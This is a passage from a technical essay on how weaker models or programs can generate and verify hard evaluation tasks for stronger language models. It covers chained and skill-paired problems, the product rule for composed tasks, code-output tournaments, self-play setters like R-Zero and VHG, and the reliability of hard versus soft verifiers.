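4. If both agree, the system joins the old facts to the new ones, deletes the question about Jack and keeps only the question about Jill.

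The lengthened problem becomes the starting point for the next link. A third link might add that Ravi has 5 more pens than Jill, which makes the answer 17. The subject sees all the facts but only the last question, so it has to work out that it needs Jack's total first. Patel and colleagues started from about 2,300 problems, made 15 attempts to extend each one, and repeated the process three times. Problems could grow to eight links.

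The two models check one easy step at a time, so they can verify the answer to a problem they would fail to solve as a whole. However, they are soft verifiers, and a wrong step passes if both make the same mistake.

For documents, GPT-4o invents a person with a question, such as a graduate student in New York who wants to refuse a rent increase, and writes an answer with several points. It then writes similar questions whose answers are irrelevant, such as how to raise a subtenant's rent, and spreads everything over about 11 documents. For code, GPT-4o-mini writes a function that calls at least four small helper functions, along with a description of what it should do. The subject has to recreate the function from the description, using a repository that contains the relevant helpers and 100 irrelevant ones. Running the code shows whether it succeeded.

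Patel and colleagues tested 15 models. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored highest in each domain, with 63.2% on documents, 38.2% on code and 65.4% on mathematics. As a baseline, the researchers prompted a model directly to make existing problems more complex. Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 82.5% and 88.9% on the resulting mathematics problems, and 34 of the 100 problems were ambiguous or had faulty answers. The researchers apparently excluded the flawed problems from the scores, since all three scores are multiples of 1/63. A manual check of 100 CHASE mathematics problems found seven errors. Checking each small step therefore produced far fewer flawed problems than asking for a hard problem all at once.

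### Whether CHASE outdid its own generator

Patel and colleagues designed CHASE to produce problems that are hard for the model that generates them, and the main results suggest that they succeeded. GPT-4o-mini scored 94.2% on GSM8k, a standard set of school word problems, but only 48.4% on the chained problems it had written.

Most of that drop came from a filter. Before fixing the benchmark, the researchers ran GPT-4o-mini on the pool of problems and discarded roughly 75% of those it solved. If p is the share of the pool it could solve, then it could solve 0.25p / (1 − 0.75p) of the problems left after filtering. Setting that share equal to 0.484 gives p ≈ 0.79. The pool's size suggests a higher figure, since cutting about 1,500 problems to 500 with this filter alone requires p ≈ 0.89. Before filtering, GPT-4o-mini could probably solve between 79% and 89% of the problems it wrote.

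The filter also raised the share of flawed problems. A model usually appears to fail a problem with a wrong answer key, so the filter keeps nearly all such problems. At seven errors per hundred, the final 500 would contain about 35 flawed problems, only 2% or 3% of the original 1,500.

The filter can't explain everything, though. GPT-4o-mini, which generated the problems, failed 51.6% of the final set. Even if those failures included every flawed problem, more than 40% of the benchmark consisted of problems that had correct answer keys and that GPT-4o-mini still failed. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 85 more of the 500 problems than GPT-4o-mini, so it solved at least 85 that GPT-4o-mini failed.

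These successes only weakly resemble beyond-prober findings. GPT-4o-mini worked out the answer to each link as it wrote the link, so it could have reached the final answer by solving the links one at a time. A subject that solves the whole problem in one response is better at keeping track of a long calculation, but it hasn't shown any skill that the prober lacks.

The code problems make a better case for CHASE, because the filter removed only 90 of 590. Even if GPT-4o-mini had solved all 90, it would have solved at most 31% of the unfiltered set, so most of the problems were too hard for it. The difficulty seems to come mainly from having to find the relevant helper functions in about 17,000 tokens of text. During the quality check, Gemini 1.5 Flash reproduced each function correctly when shown only the relevant helpers, but it scored 28.6% when they were scattered through the repository.

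### Pairing distant skills

*AI-Assisted Generation of Difficult Math Questions* (2024) was an early test of pairing skills and introduced a benchmark called MATH². The researchers had a language model label the skills used in MATH, a set of competition problems, which produced a list of 114. They then drew random pairs of skills from different parts of the subject. A model (GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus or one of two others) rejected pairs that were too similar, wrote a question for each remaining pair, tried to solve it while looking for flaws, and graded it against seven criteria. The model then solved the question four more times, and the system discarded the question if all four answers differed.

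Many of the questions were still unsolvable or nonsensical, or barely used one of the two skills. Graduate students chose the promising ones and edited 130 of the 210 that made the final set. They also changed 97 of the solutions. For example, a model had written a question about the smallest and largest prime factors of 15⁴ + 16⁴, which a computer can find by brute force. The editor changed it to ask for the two smallest prime factors of 23¹⁷ + 17¹⁷. That number is too long to write out in a test, but 23 + 17 = 40 must divide it because the power is odd. So 2 and 5 are factors, and a quick check rules out 3.

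The models sometimes wrote good questions that they could not answer, which is what a weak prober needs. But their solutions were often wrong, so the answer key depended on people. Chaining and hiding avoid this problem because the answer is known before the task is written.

Every model scored lower on MATH² than on MATH. The researchers also found, unexpectedly, that a model's score on MATH² was close to the square of its score on MATH. For example, GPT-4o scored 77.5% on MATH and 60.3% on MATH², and the square of 77.5% is 60.1%.

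### The product rule

The square follows from elementary probability. Let a task have k steps, all of which the subject must get right. Its chance of success is exactly

P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1 was right) × … × P(step k, given all earlier steps were right).

An evaluator can predict a subject's success on a composed task from separate tests of each step if two assumptions hold. Success at one step must not change the chance of success at the next, and each step must be as easy inside the composed task as it is alone. The subject's chance of completing the task is then p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ, where each p is its success rate on that step alone. If every step has the same rate p, the chance is pᵏ. A subject that gets 95% of single steps right would complete ten in a row about 60% of the time.

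The simulated humanoid in *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* (2026) is a small example of the assumptions failing. It had to walk through a door and then go to an object. Its success rates on the separate tasks multiply to 89%, but it completed the sequence only 71% of the time. It got through the door in 85% of runs and then reached the object in 83% of those. The robot sometimes came out of the doorway facing the wrong way, with the object out of view, which made the second task harder than it had been alone.

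Suppose a model applies skill i correctly with probability sᵢ, so its MATH score, X, is roughly the average of these probabilities. It solves a MATH² question that needs skills i and j with probability sᵢ × sⱼ. If the two skills are drawn independently, the average of those products is X², and with k skills per question it would be Xᵏ. For example, if a model has half its skills at 100% and half at 50%, X is 75% and X² is 56%. If strong skills were always paired with strong ones and weak with weak, the average would rise to 62.5% even though the model was no better at combining them.

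The table compares predictions with results. The last four rows come from *R-Horizon*, and AIME is an American school mathematics competition.

| Model | Parts joined | Score on one part | Product rule predicts | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 skills (MATH²) | 77.5% | 60.1% | 60.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 skills (MATH²) | 69.9% | 48.8% | 42.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 2 skills (MATH²) | 72.7% | 52.9% | 63.4% |
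| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 5 problems (AIME 2024) | 93.7% | 72.2% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 5 problems (AIME 2025) | 92.3% | 67.0% | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5 problems (AIME 2025) | 87.3% | 50.7% | 24.6% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 16 problems (MATH) | 93.6% | 34.7% | 0% |

MATH² interprets the square relationship as evidence that its questions require a nontrivial combination of two skills. The relationship suggests that both skills are needed, but its derivation assumes that combining them adds no difficulty, so two unrelated questions joined together would produce the same square. When a score matches the product of the separate success rates, as GPT-4o's does on MATH², the composed task has mostly measured how often small errors accumulate, and the evaluator could have calculated the result without running the test.

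A score well away from the product is more informative. Three of the five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, scored noticeably above the square. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning gave these models more general reasoning. But with only 210 questions, a score near 60% has a margin of error of about 6.6 percentage points. OpenAI's o1-preview scored just 3 points above its prediction. Only DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, at 10.5 points above, is clearly outside the margin, and something unrelated to mathematics, such as answers cut off before the end, could have lowered its MATH score and therefore the score predicted for it. The editors also favoured questions that models had answered wrongly and made some of them harder, so the general closeness to the square may be partly a coincidence.

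### What a shortfall can mean

A score far below the product means that the subject does worse on the parts together than apart. An inability to combine them is one possible cause, but several other things can also go wrong when parts share a prompt.

In *R-Horizon*, most errors on longer chains were ordinary mistakes in solving individual problems, and mistakes in carrying one answer over to the next problem were much rarer. Models also stopped before the last problem and spent too much of their reasoning on the early ones. The shortfall therefore reflects difficulty sustaining performance over a long chain more than difficulty linking the problems. Training can reduce it without much change in single-problem accuracy. R1-Qwen-7B solved 93.6% of single MATH problems but only 11.8% of eight-problem chains. Training on four-problem chains raised accuracy on the eight-problem chains to 50.6%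 and left single-problem accuracy almost unchanged at 94.6%, while training on single problems did not improve accuracy on the chains.

Even unrelated problems can interfere with each other. In *Compositional Hardness of Code in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Rothberg and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 3 8B to solve two unrelated programming problems in one response. They measured the average number of attempts needed for one success, which under the product rule should equal the product of the averages for each problem alone. Most pairs of easy problems took about twice the predicted number of attempts. Most pairs of harder contest problems took at least five times the predicted number, and some took 20 times. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to noise that each problem adds to the model's internal representation of the other. A 70-billion-parameter version handled the same contest pairs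 much better, but most groups of four problems still took it more than five to ten times the predicted number.

Retries can make a subject look worse at combining skills than it is. Suppose a subject solves each of two problems half the time and gets four attempts. It has a 94% chance of solving each problem at least once, and multiplying those chances gives 88%. But the chance that at least one of the four attempts gets both right is only 68%, even though the problems don't affect each other. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* that this gap always appears with two or more attempts. They also found that four DeepSeek models solved the second of two unrelated mathematics problems 36.2% of the time when the prompt left out the first problem, and 57.2% when it included the first answer. That answer was of no mathematical use,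 so the difference probably comes from the wording and layout of the two prompts.

Some failures on composed tasks are failures to combine skills. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, gave 12 open models examples of two simple operations, each marked by a symbol: replacing words with their opposites and swapping their order. Given "Rich Humble" and both symbols, a model should answer "Proud Poor". The models often performed only one operation, and more examples of the separate operations made this worse. The cause is visible in the wrong answers, because a model that replaces the words but doesn't swap them produces "Poor Proud". A prober can diagnose such failures the same way, by working out in advance what the subject would answer if it applied only one of the skills.

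An evaluator also has to confirm that the subject has the component skills before attributing a failure to combining them. *Composition Collapse* (2026) tested questions that join several facts, and counted a failure only when the model knew each fact stably. This requirement excluded between 15% and 44% of the cases that a looser check had accepted.

An evaluator can separate these explanations by testing the same problems in three conditions: alone, together in one prompt but unlinked, and linked so that the second depends on the first. Suppose a subject solves each of two problems 90% of the time alone. If its successes were independent, it would solve both 81% of the time. If it actually solves both 70% of the time when they share a prompt and 50% when they are linked, then sharing a prompt lowers the rate by 11 points and linking lowers it by another 20. Only the 20-point drop is evidence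 about combining skills, and it includes cases where a wrong first answer made the second wrong too.

### The pull of the weaker skill

Results on broader abilities suggest that the weaker of two skills matters more, whereas the product rule treats them alike. *Law of the Weakest Link* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced CrossEval, a benchmark of 1,400 human-written prompts. Half test single abilities, such as reasoning, coding or image recognition, and half test pairs of them. A model rated the responses of 17 language models from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescaled the averages to a maximum of 100.

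In 58 cases, a model's two component scores differed by more than 3 points. The combined score was lower than both component scores in 38 of these cases. In the other 20, it fell between the two but closer to the lower one.

The 38 cases are weaker evidence than they appear. The product of two success rates is lower than both unless one is 100% or 0%, so accumulated error alone would put every combined score below both component scores. More notably, the combined scores stayed close to the weaker component's score. Claude 3 Haiku scored 51.0 for image recognition, 56.8 for reasoning and 49.9 for tasks that needed both. If these were success rates, the product would be 29, but they are quality ratings that give credit for partly good answers, so they can't be compared directly with the product rule. The single and paired prompts also differ, and some of the gap may come from one set being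 harder.

The researchers got better evidence from an experiment that changed one ability at a time. When they gave Claude 3 Haiku instructions that raised its image recognition score by 3.7 points and lowered its reasoning score by 1.4, its combined score rose by 4.6. Instructions that raised reasoning by 2.9 points and lowered image recognition by 1.0 cut the combined score by 3.5, although the product of the two ability scores would have risen slightly. Across two models, one ability rose while the other fell in ten cases, and in nine of them the combined score moved in the same direction as the weaker ability. With 100 prompts per ability, some of these changes will be noise.

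A prober looking for failures should pair the subject's weakest skill with other skills. Pairs of strong skills are more useful for finding capabilities, because success on them is less likely to depend on luck with a weak skill.

### Composed tasks for agents

Recent work has moved from written problems to tasks in which a model acts over many steps. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) assembles office workflows from a library of skills, each with a list of what it needs and produces. A generator links the activities in a workflow so that later ones use earlier results or compete for the same resources. A rule-based program then carries out the whole workflow, so the proof that the task is possible doesn't depend on any language model's ability.

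The researchers ran five models on 1,050 workflows. Between the smallest and largest workflows, the average share of activities completed fell from 90.4% to 46.8%. Grok 4.6 finished 90.0% of the smallest workflows and 52.4% of the largest, while GPT-5.6 Sol went from 51.4% to 1.9%. The average share completed would stay the same if every activity were as easy in a long workflow as in a short one and failures never spread. Some of the fall comes from early failures blocking later work, but models also stopped early. Of the failed final answers on the largest workflows, 54.0% left more than three-quarters of the activities undone with over half the permitted tool calls unused, compared with 2.4% on the smallest. Failures also occurred in the links between activities. In the social-media environment, the share of correctly calculated results that a later step rejected, for instance because they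 drew on the wrong historical source, rose from 3.4% to 16.5%.

*ChainWorld* (Siu, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) joins existing computer tasks, such as editing a file or changing a setting, into 347 chains of two to four and keeps the original program that checks each task. The best model, GPT 5.5, completed 63% of tasks but only 31% of whole chains when it received the tasks one at a time. This gap need not mean a separate problem with long tasks, because the product rule predicts a similar chain rate of (0.63² + 0.63³ + 0.63⁴) / 3, or 27%, if the three lengths were equally common. When all the tasks came in one prompt, GPT 5.5 completed 49% of tasks and 15% of chains, and the rule predicts 14%. The more interesting result is the 14-point drop in its success on individual tasks when they all came in one prompt. All these task rates were measured within chains, so they don't show how much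 harder the tasks were than they would have been alone.

In a sample of 320 failures, 60% were near misses, with roughly the right output but a wrong value or format. When tasks arrived one at a time, 15% of failures came from models that did almost nothing in later turns before declaring the job finished. Only 3% of failures came from the software or the setup, so the chains were sound.

Chains with five dependent steps are still hard for newer models. *HospitalBench* (2026) had models control a simulated robot doing ten hospital chores, each with five such steps. Only two runs completed all five steps, one by GPT-6.1 Terra and one by GPT-6.1 Sol, both on the same chore. Each model made only one attempt at each combination of chore, starting point and effort level, so the results don't rank the models.

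### What composition can and cannot reach

The number of possible combinations quickly exceeds what an evaluator can test. The 114 skills behind MATH² form 6,441 pairs and 240,464 triples, and the 210 finished questions can cover at most about 3% of the pairs. A program that writes chains can produce far more tests, but each pair needs many questions. If the product rule predicts 60%, an evaluator needs about 190 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point departure. Doing this for every pair would take about 1.2 million questions. Even if no pair departed from its prediction, the usual 5% threshold would flag about 320 pairs by chance.

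The number of pairs also depends on how finely the skills are divided. Splitting each of the 114 in two would give 25,878 pairs without adding any mathematics, so an evaluator who counts every new pair as a new kind of finding is mostly counting volume. A pair adds to reach when its result could not have been predicted from the separate skills, for example when the subject has mastered each skill but fails when they are combined, or when it does much better than the product of its success rates on the two. A weak prober can discover such results because the answer key for a chained or hidden task doesn't depend on solving the whole task.

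Composition is also limited by the material it starts from. Chains in the style of *R-Horizon* need mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Of the 361 desktop tasks available to Siu and colleagues, only 189 were used in chains, partly because some tasks delete files or settings that later tasks would need. All 114 MATH² skills come from competition problems, and the questions cover 109 of them. None of the 6,441 pairs of skills would show whether a subject could design proteins or find flaws in a legal argument. However a prober combines the skills on its list, it needs new seed tasks to test for any others.

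## Using programs to settle the right answer

A composed task gets its answer key from seed tasks that somebody has already solved. For other tasks, a weak prober needs another source of correct answers because it can't rely on its own solutions. A hard verifier, such as a program that runs code, does algebra or checks a proof, can often provide them. It works the same way whichever model wrote the task, so the prober can mark answers to questions it would get wrong itself.

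### Running, reversing and checking

The simplest way to get the right answer is to run the task. The prober writes a short program and asks the subject what the program will print. The subject has to trace the program step by step in text, while the prober can run it to get the output. The same approach works for anything a computer can simulate exactly, such as the position in a board game after a given series of moves.

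A prober can also choose the answer first and build the question around it, as in the puzzles that give the product of two primes and ask for the primes. *Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a model that proposes and solves its own coding tasks, some working forwards from a program's input and others backwards from its output. Suppose a program squares its input and adds 1, so that 3 gives 10. The prober can ask for the output, for an input that gives 10, or for a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs. If the subject offers −3 as the input, running the program shows that this is also right, even though the prober had only 3 in mind.

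Some tasks need no answer key because a program can check whatever the subject produces. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, the prober states a theorem, the subject writes a proof, and the software accepts it only if every step follows. The prober doesn't have to know whether the theorem is true. If the subject finds no proof, an evaluator can sometimes settle the matter by asking for a proof that the theorem is false. But Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what the prober intended. If a careless definition makes the theorem apply to nothing, a trivial proof will pass.

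### An integral built from its answer

Solving an indefinite integral means finding a function with a given derivative. Differentiation follows fixed rules, while integration often takes guesswork, so integrals suit a prober that starts from the answer. *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (Lai, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces VHG, a system that writes such problems. One of them can be reconstructed as follows.

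1. Start from a simple function, −1/x.
2. Multiply it by sin(ln|x|), which gives the hidden answer F(x) = −sin(ln|x|)/x.
3. Differentiate F with the product rule. The derivative of −1/x is 1/x², and the derivative of sin(ln|x|) is cos(ln|x|)/x, so F′(x) = sin(ln|x|)/x² − cos(ln|x|)/x².
4. Ask the subject for ∫ (sin(ln|x|) − cos(ln|x|))/x² dx.

The subject is given only the last line. For positive x, it could substitute u = ln x to get ∫ e⁻ᵘ(sin u − cos u) du, whose integrand is the derivative of −e⁻ᵘ sin u. A program can mark the answer by differentiating it and comparing the result with the integrand in the question, so a correct answer passes even if it has an unfamiliar form or an added constant.

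In VHG, the language model writes both the integrand and the hidden answer, and an algebra program called SymPy checks that they match. Early in training, only 30.6% of the model's pairs matched. An evaluator who only needs correct answer keys could have SymPy differentiate the answer to get the integrand, which would prevent most of these errors. SymPy sometimes rejects a correct pair because it can't show that two formulas are equal, but this only loses a good problem. The check kept 4,076 of the 18,663 candidates in one batch, and a later check confirmed all but two of those.

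### Questions about what code prints

Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown (2025), in *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval*, ran a tournament of code-output questions. Six models played 50 rounds: four Claude models from Anthropic (Haiku 3, Haiku 3.5, Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4), Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and GPT-4o. In each round, every model had up to three attempts to write a program and nine wrong answers to go with it. The program had to run without error and differ enough from the model's earlier ones. An isolated computing environment ran the program to get the right answer. All six models then answered the question, including the one that wrote it.

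A model's answer to a multiple-choice question can change with the options and their order. The researchers therefore asked each question many times, each time mixing the right answer with three of the nine wrong ones, until the estimate of the model's accuracy was stable. They then ranked the models with TrueSkill, a rating system for competitive games.

Even the weakest setters were useful because the answers came from running the code. Three of the six models began with questions they could not answer themselves, and Haiku 3.5 never wrote one that it answered correctly more than 55% of the time. An answer key based on Haiku's own answers would often have been wrong.

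The researchers also tested whether weaker models could rank stronger ones. They ran a tournament among GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the two Haiku models, then gave the resulting questions to Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4. The questions separated the two Sonnet models, and the ranking hardly changed when the Sonnets later joined the game and set their own questions.

Ranking two strong models is much easier than discovering a new kind of capability, because one model only has to answer more questions correctly than the other, and every question can test the same skill. A question that Sonnet 4 solves but its setter failed to solve is a beyond-prober finding, but one more question about tracing code adds little to reach. The tournament was better at exposing particular weaknesses. Gemini 2.0 Flash always got one question right that Sonnet 3.5 always got wrong, although Sonnet 3.5 ranked higher overall.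 All the setters may also share a blind spot, which no question in the game would reveal.

A more practical limit is that any model with a code interpreter can run the program and read off the answer. Evaluators have to take that tool away, and they then learn little about how the same model works as an agent. Gould and colleagues point out that programs can express many other tasks, including counting letters, spatial puzzles and chess, but the subject could use its tools to solve many of those too.

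### How wrong keys crowd out real failures

A prober that writes its own answer keys will get some of them wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 tasks have wrong keys, and the subject really fails 45 of the other 900, or 5%. The subject will also appear to fail all 100 tasks with wrong keys, unless it gives the same wrong answer as the key. If that never happens, 100 of the 145 apparent failures, or 69%, come from wrong keys, even though only 10% of the keys are wrong.

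A verifier that catches 90% of the 100 wrong keys leaves ten. If it rejects no correct keys, ten of the 55 remaining failures are spurious, or 18%. In general, if w is the share of tasks with wrong keys and f is the subject's failure rate on tasks with correct keys, the spurious share of failures is w / (w + (1 − w)f). The table gives this share for three subjects on the same 1,000 tasks.

| Subject's real failure rate | No verifier | Verifier catches 90% of bad keys | Verifier catches 99% |
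|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 69% | 18% | 2% |
| 1% | 92% | 53% | 10% |

A stronger subject has fewer real failures, but the number of wrong keys stays the same, so a verifier that was good enough for last year's model may be too weak for the next one. Evaluators can recheck the keys only for tasks the subject appears to fail, which in the original example means 145 tasks instead of 1,000.

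Wrong answer keys affect the list of successes far less, because the subject passes a task with a wrong key only by giving the same wrong answer. If it did so on five of the 100 such tasks, five of its 860 passes, or 0.6%, would be spurious.

Flawed questions do the most damage when a system deliberately looks for failures. CHASE's filter kept nearly every flawed problem because the generator appeared to fail them. Training a prober to make the subject fail is riskier still, since the easiest way to do that is to write questions that have wrong reference answers or no answer.

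### Why majority votes weaken on harder tasks

Without a program, a system can ask a model the same question several times and use its most common answer as the answer key. *R-Zero* (2025) uses this method to train two copies of one model, a challenger that writes mathematics questions and a solver that answers them. The challenger earns the highest reward when half of the solver's answers match its most common one. The system then trains the solver on questions for which that share is between 0.3 and 0.8. After three rounds, one 4-billion-parameter model had gained 6.49 points on mathematics benchmarks.

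A vote produces a correct answer key only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. Suppose the solver always makes the same mistake when it gets a question wrong. If it is right 80% of the time, a majority of nine attempts will be right 98% of the time. That figure falls to 73% if the solver's accuracy is 60%, and to 27% if its accuracy is 40%. At 40%, adding more votes makes the wrong answer even more likely to win. Mistakes scattered over many answers do less harm, since the right answer can win with fewer than half the votes.

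As R-Zero's challenger learned to write harder questions, the answer keys, which were set by vote, became less reliable. According to VentureBeat's *Forget data labeling Tencent's R-Zero shows how LLMs can train themselves*, the researchers compared the keys with a stronger model's answers and found that accuracy fell from 79% in the first round to 63% by the third.

Many questions also had no right answer to vote for. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, had GPT-5.6 Sol judge 200 questions from each of five rounds of R-Zero. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% to 39.5%. It was 27.6% among the questions that R-Zero kept for training in the fifth round, which implies that an invalid question was about 1.7 times as likely to pass the filter as a valid one. This is probably because ambiguous or contradictory questions divide the solver's answers, and R-Zero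 treats a divided vote as a sign of suitable difficulty.

To test whether the flawed questions hurt training, the researchers trained a model separately on the original 1,273 questions and on a version in which GPT-5.6 Sol had repaired the 507 invalid ones. The model averaged 46.2% across seven mathematics benchmarks before training, 46.5% after training on the original set, and 49.9% after training on the repaired set.

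Voting also produces a wrong key if the voting model never reaches the right answer, which matters even more for a weak prober. Lai and colleagues note a related effect in R-Zero. The winning answer needs at least one vote, so with ten attempts no retained question can have a measured accuracy below 10%. The hardest valid questions are therefore missing from the set or have wrong keys. Wrong keys would make a stronger subject's correct answers look like failures, a risk with any key taken from a weaker model.

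### Rewarding only problems that pass a check

VHG still trains its setter to write problems that a solver fails, but it pays nothing for a problem that the verifier rejects. The reward for a problem x with proposed answer y is

R(x, y) = V(x, y) × (1 − A(x, y)),

where V is 1 if the verifier accepts the pair and 0 if it doesn't, and A is the solver's accuracy. A valid integral that the solver gets right in three attempts out of ten earns 0.7. An integral with a wrong key earns nothing, although the solver appears to fail it every time. If only failures counted, it would earn the maximum of 1.

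The setter and the solver both started as Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters. The setter first learned from demonstrations written by a larger DeepSeek model. During the first 50 steps of reward training, it mainly learned to write valid problems, and the valid share rose from 30.6% to 65.2%. The problems then became harder. By step 200, the valid share was 75.5%, and the solver's success rate on valid problems had fallen from 42.0% to 17.6%.

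Lai and colleagues then collected problems that the latest solver had failed in all ten attempts and gave them to Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The problems were difficult for these larger models too. Any problem that a larger model solved would be close to a beyond-prober finding, because the answer is certain and a copy of the setter's base model had failed to find it. But ten failures don't prove that the small model could never succeed. A model that solves a problem 26% of the time will still fail all ten attempts about 5% of the time.

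Training on the problems also made the solver better. The researchers tested it on three sets of integrals written by people: 66 problems from the competition level of the AntiderivBench benchmark, 177 from its qualifying level, and a stress test of 532 problems they collected. The table shows how often a single attempt succeeded.

| Training | Competition | Qualifying | Stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
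| None | 28.8% | 52.5% | 43.3% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 38.8% | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| The same, with VHG's demonstration data added | 42.9% | 66.6% | 57.4% |
| R-Zero, three rounds | 30.5% | 62.0% | 51.0% |
| VHG, three rounds | 51.0% | 74.6% | 67.8% |

The 20.5-point lead over R-Zero on the competition set overstates what the verifier contributed, because R-Zero did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning. VHG led the best ordinary run by 8.1 points. Lai and colleagues compared complete systems and did not match their total computing power. Most of the gain over all three sets came in the first round, which added 20.0 points, while the second added 2.9 and the third 0.8.

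These scores show that the problems were good training material, which is only indirect evidence about probing. A reliable answer key also doesn't guarantee varied problems. In a check after the first round, only 102 of the 249 valid integrals from VHG's setter were distinct. One showcase problem that the small model failed to solve is an existing function multiplied by log x, with the three terms of the product rule written out. Such a problem can be long and hard to untangle but require only the skills that shorter ones do.

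R-Zero's questions were repetitive too. Li and colleagues found that three types of question made up 59.5% of a sample of 200 from its fifth round. R-Zero's repetition penalty compared only the wording of questions, so it treated the most common type as 22 separate groups.

### Solver effort as a fixed scale of difficulty

VHG and R-Zero measure difficulty by the performance of a model that is still learning, so the scale shifts during training. A 60% failure rate in the third round can mean a harder problem than the same rate in the first. *Teaching LLMs to Generate Challenging MILP Instances via Solver Feedback* (Singla, Pareek and colleagues, 2026) instead measures difficulty with a conventional program that stays the same throughout training.

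Their tasks are optimisation problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers, such as choosing which warehouses to open in order to supply every customer at the lowest cost. The solver, a program called SCIP, first ignores the whole-number rule, which gives a limit on how good any solution could be. It tightens this limit with extra constraints called cuts. Then it splits the problem into smaller cases, called nodes, until it has proved which solution is best. The proven best value can serve as the answer key, and the number of nodes measures how much searching the problem took.

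A problem earns no reward unless the solver can read it, find a solution and prove a finite best value. Other rules exclude tricks such as extreme coefficients, which slow the solver without making the underlying problem harder. For the problems that remain, the hardness score is

H = 0.25 × min(g / 0.1, 1) + 0.75 × min(log N / log 5,000, 1),

where g is the relative gap between the tightened limit and the best solution, and N is the number of nodes. The full reward adds smaller terms for matching the requested size and for structural variety.

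Before training, Gemma-4-12B wrote small warehouse problems with a median gap of 1.8% and a median of 22 nodes. A problem with those values scores 0.32. After training, the medians were 3.0% and 109 nodes, which give 0.49. Across four size ranges, training multiplied the median number of nodes on warehouse problems by 1.7 to 5.0. The increase was similar for problems about dividing a network in two, but problems about packing items into containers stayed easy.

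A fixed scale can still measure the wrong thing. In one experiment, the researchers used a different solver, HiGHS, and measured the gap before any cuts. The model learned to write loosely worded constraints that HiGHS handled badly. HiGHS solved at most 6% of the problems without searching, while SCIP and another solver, Gurobi, solved between a third and more than half. Measuring after the cuts largely avoided this. When the researchers ran the main problems through HiGHS and Gurobi, the trained model's problems were still the hardest in every comparison except one, where all the models' problems were easy.

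A prober could use solver effort to order tasks by difficulty before any subject has attempted them. But the experiments measured difficulty for optimisation programs. A long table of numbers may make a problem hard for a language model even if the solver needs no search. Before relying on the scale, an evaluator would have to check that language models' success rates fall as the node count rises.

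### Hard and soft verifiers compared

A hard verifier can still be wrong if its program doesn't match the question. For example, if a prober writes a word problem and then a program to solve it, a bug in the program will produce a wrong answer key every time it runs. Code-output questions avoid this mismatch because they ask what the program itself outputs. Soft verifiers cover many more tasks, but their mistakes are harder to predict.

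| | Hard verifier | Soft verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error | Checks something other than what the prober meant | Passes a fluent mistake or fails a correct answer it could not reach |
| Effect of a stronger subject | None on the check itself | Mistakes become harder to catch |
| Tasks covered | Those with a rule for a correct answer that a program can apply | Almost any task that a model can read |

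*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) compares training a model on solutions it judged itself with training it on solutions a program checked against the known answers. The tasks were logic puzzles about people who either always tell the truth or always lie. Google's Gemma 3 4B initially solved 31.0% of the puzzles. After one round of training, it solved 40.7% with self-judging and 46.6% with program checking. The best of several longer training schedules reached 44.8% with self-judging and 53.3% with program checking.

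The gap depended on the model's size. A version with 12 billion parameters reached 52.8% by judging and revising its own solutions, close to the 53.6% it reached with exact checking. A version with 1 billion parameters gained only 0.6 points from judging itself. Soft verification therefore helped the weakest model least. These models judged only their own work, not a stronger model's.

When a program can't settle the answer, the usual remedy is to have a stronger model judge it. Lai and colleagues did this when they extended VHG to general mathematics, where SymPy could no longer settle every answer. They had GPT-5.4 check each problem and its solution, and it accepted 44.9% of the 46,080 pairs. After one round of training, VHG led ordinary reinforcement learning by 1.4 points, compared with 4.3 points on integrals. The two domains differ in other ways, so the verifier may not explain the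 whole difference. GPT-5.4 was also far stronger than the 4-billion-parameter setter, and evaluators testing the newest model may not have a judge that is stronger than it.

Li and colleagues needed a stronger model only at the start. They trained the solver on examples labelled by GPT-5.6 Sol to reply "INVALID" when a question was flawed, and then rejected any question that got this reply in most of nine attempts. They also compared each new question with eight others and rewarded it only if none had the same mathematical structure. Compared with the untrained model, the new system was 5.75 points higher after ten rounds, while R-Zero was 11.57 points lower. A soft verifier can therefore help substantially if it has been trained to recognize flawed questions.

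Even a strong judge can accept a problem that doesn't test what it appears to. One of VHG's challenge problems gives two equations about the angles of a triangle and asks for a third quantity. To make an existing problem harder, the setter added that the sides a and b satisfy a/13 = b/15. That condition already follows from the two equations, and stating it makes the problem easier, because the law of tangents then gives the answer directly as (a − b)/(a + b) = −1/14. The judge's instructions were to check validity and not to require extra difficulty. The small model failed every sampled attempt, but that isn't evidence that the new condition made the problem harder.

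Soft verifiers are especially risky for beyond-prober findings, because real successes are rare on very hard tasks. Suppose a subject solves 20 of 1,000 such tasks, and the judge accepts all 20 correct answers along with 5% of the 980 wrong ones. The archive then contains 69 apparent successes, and 49 of them (71%) are false, even though the judge was right about 95% of the time.

Evaluators can often replace a soft verifier with a hard one with a little more work. Another of VHG's general mathematics problems is to count the divisors of 10! that are perfect squares. A short program can try every number up to 10! and find all 30 without a model's opinion. When a program can check only part of a task, it can check that part first. VHG's general mathematics version rejected malformed answers and near-copies before consulting GPT-5.4.

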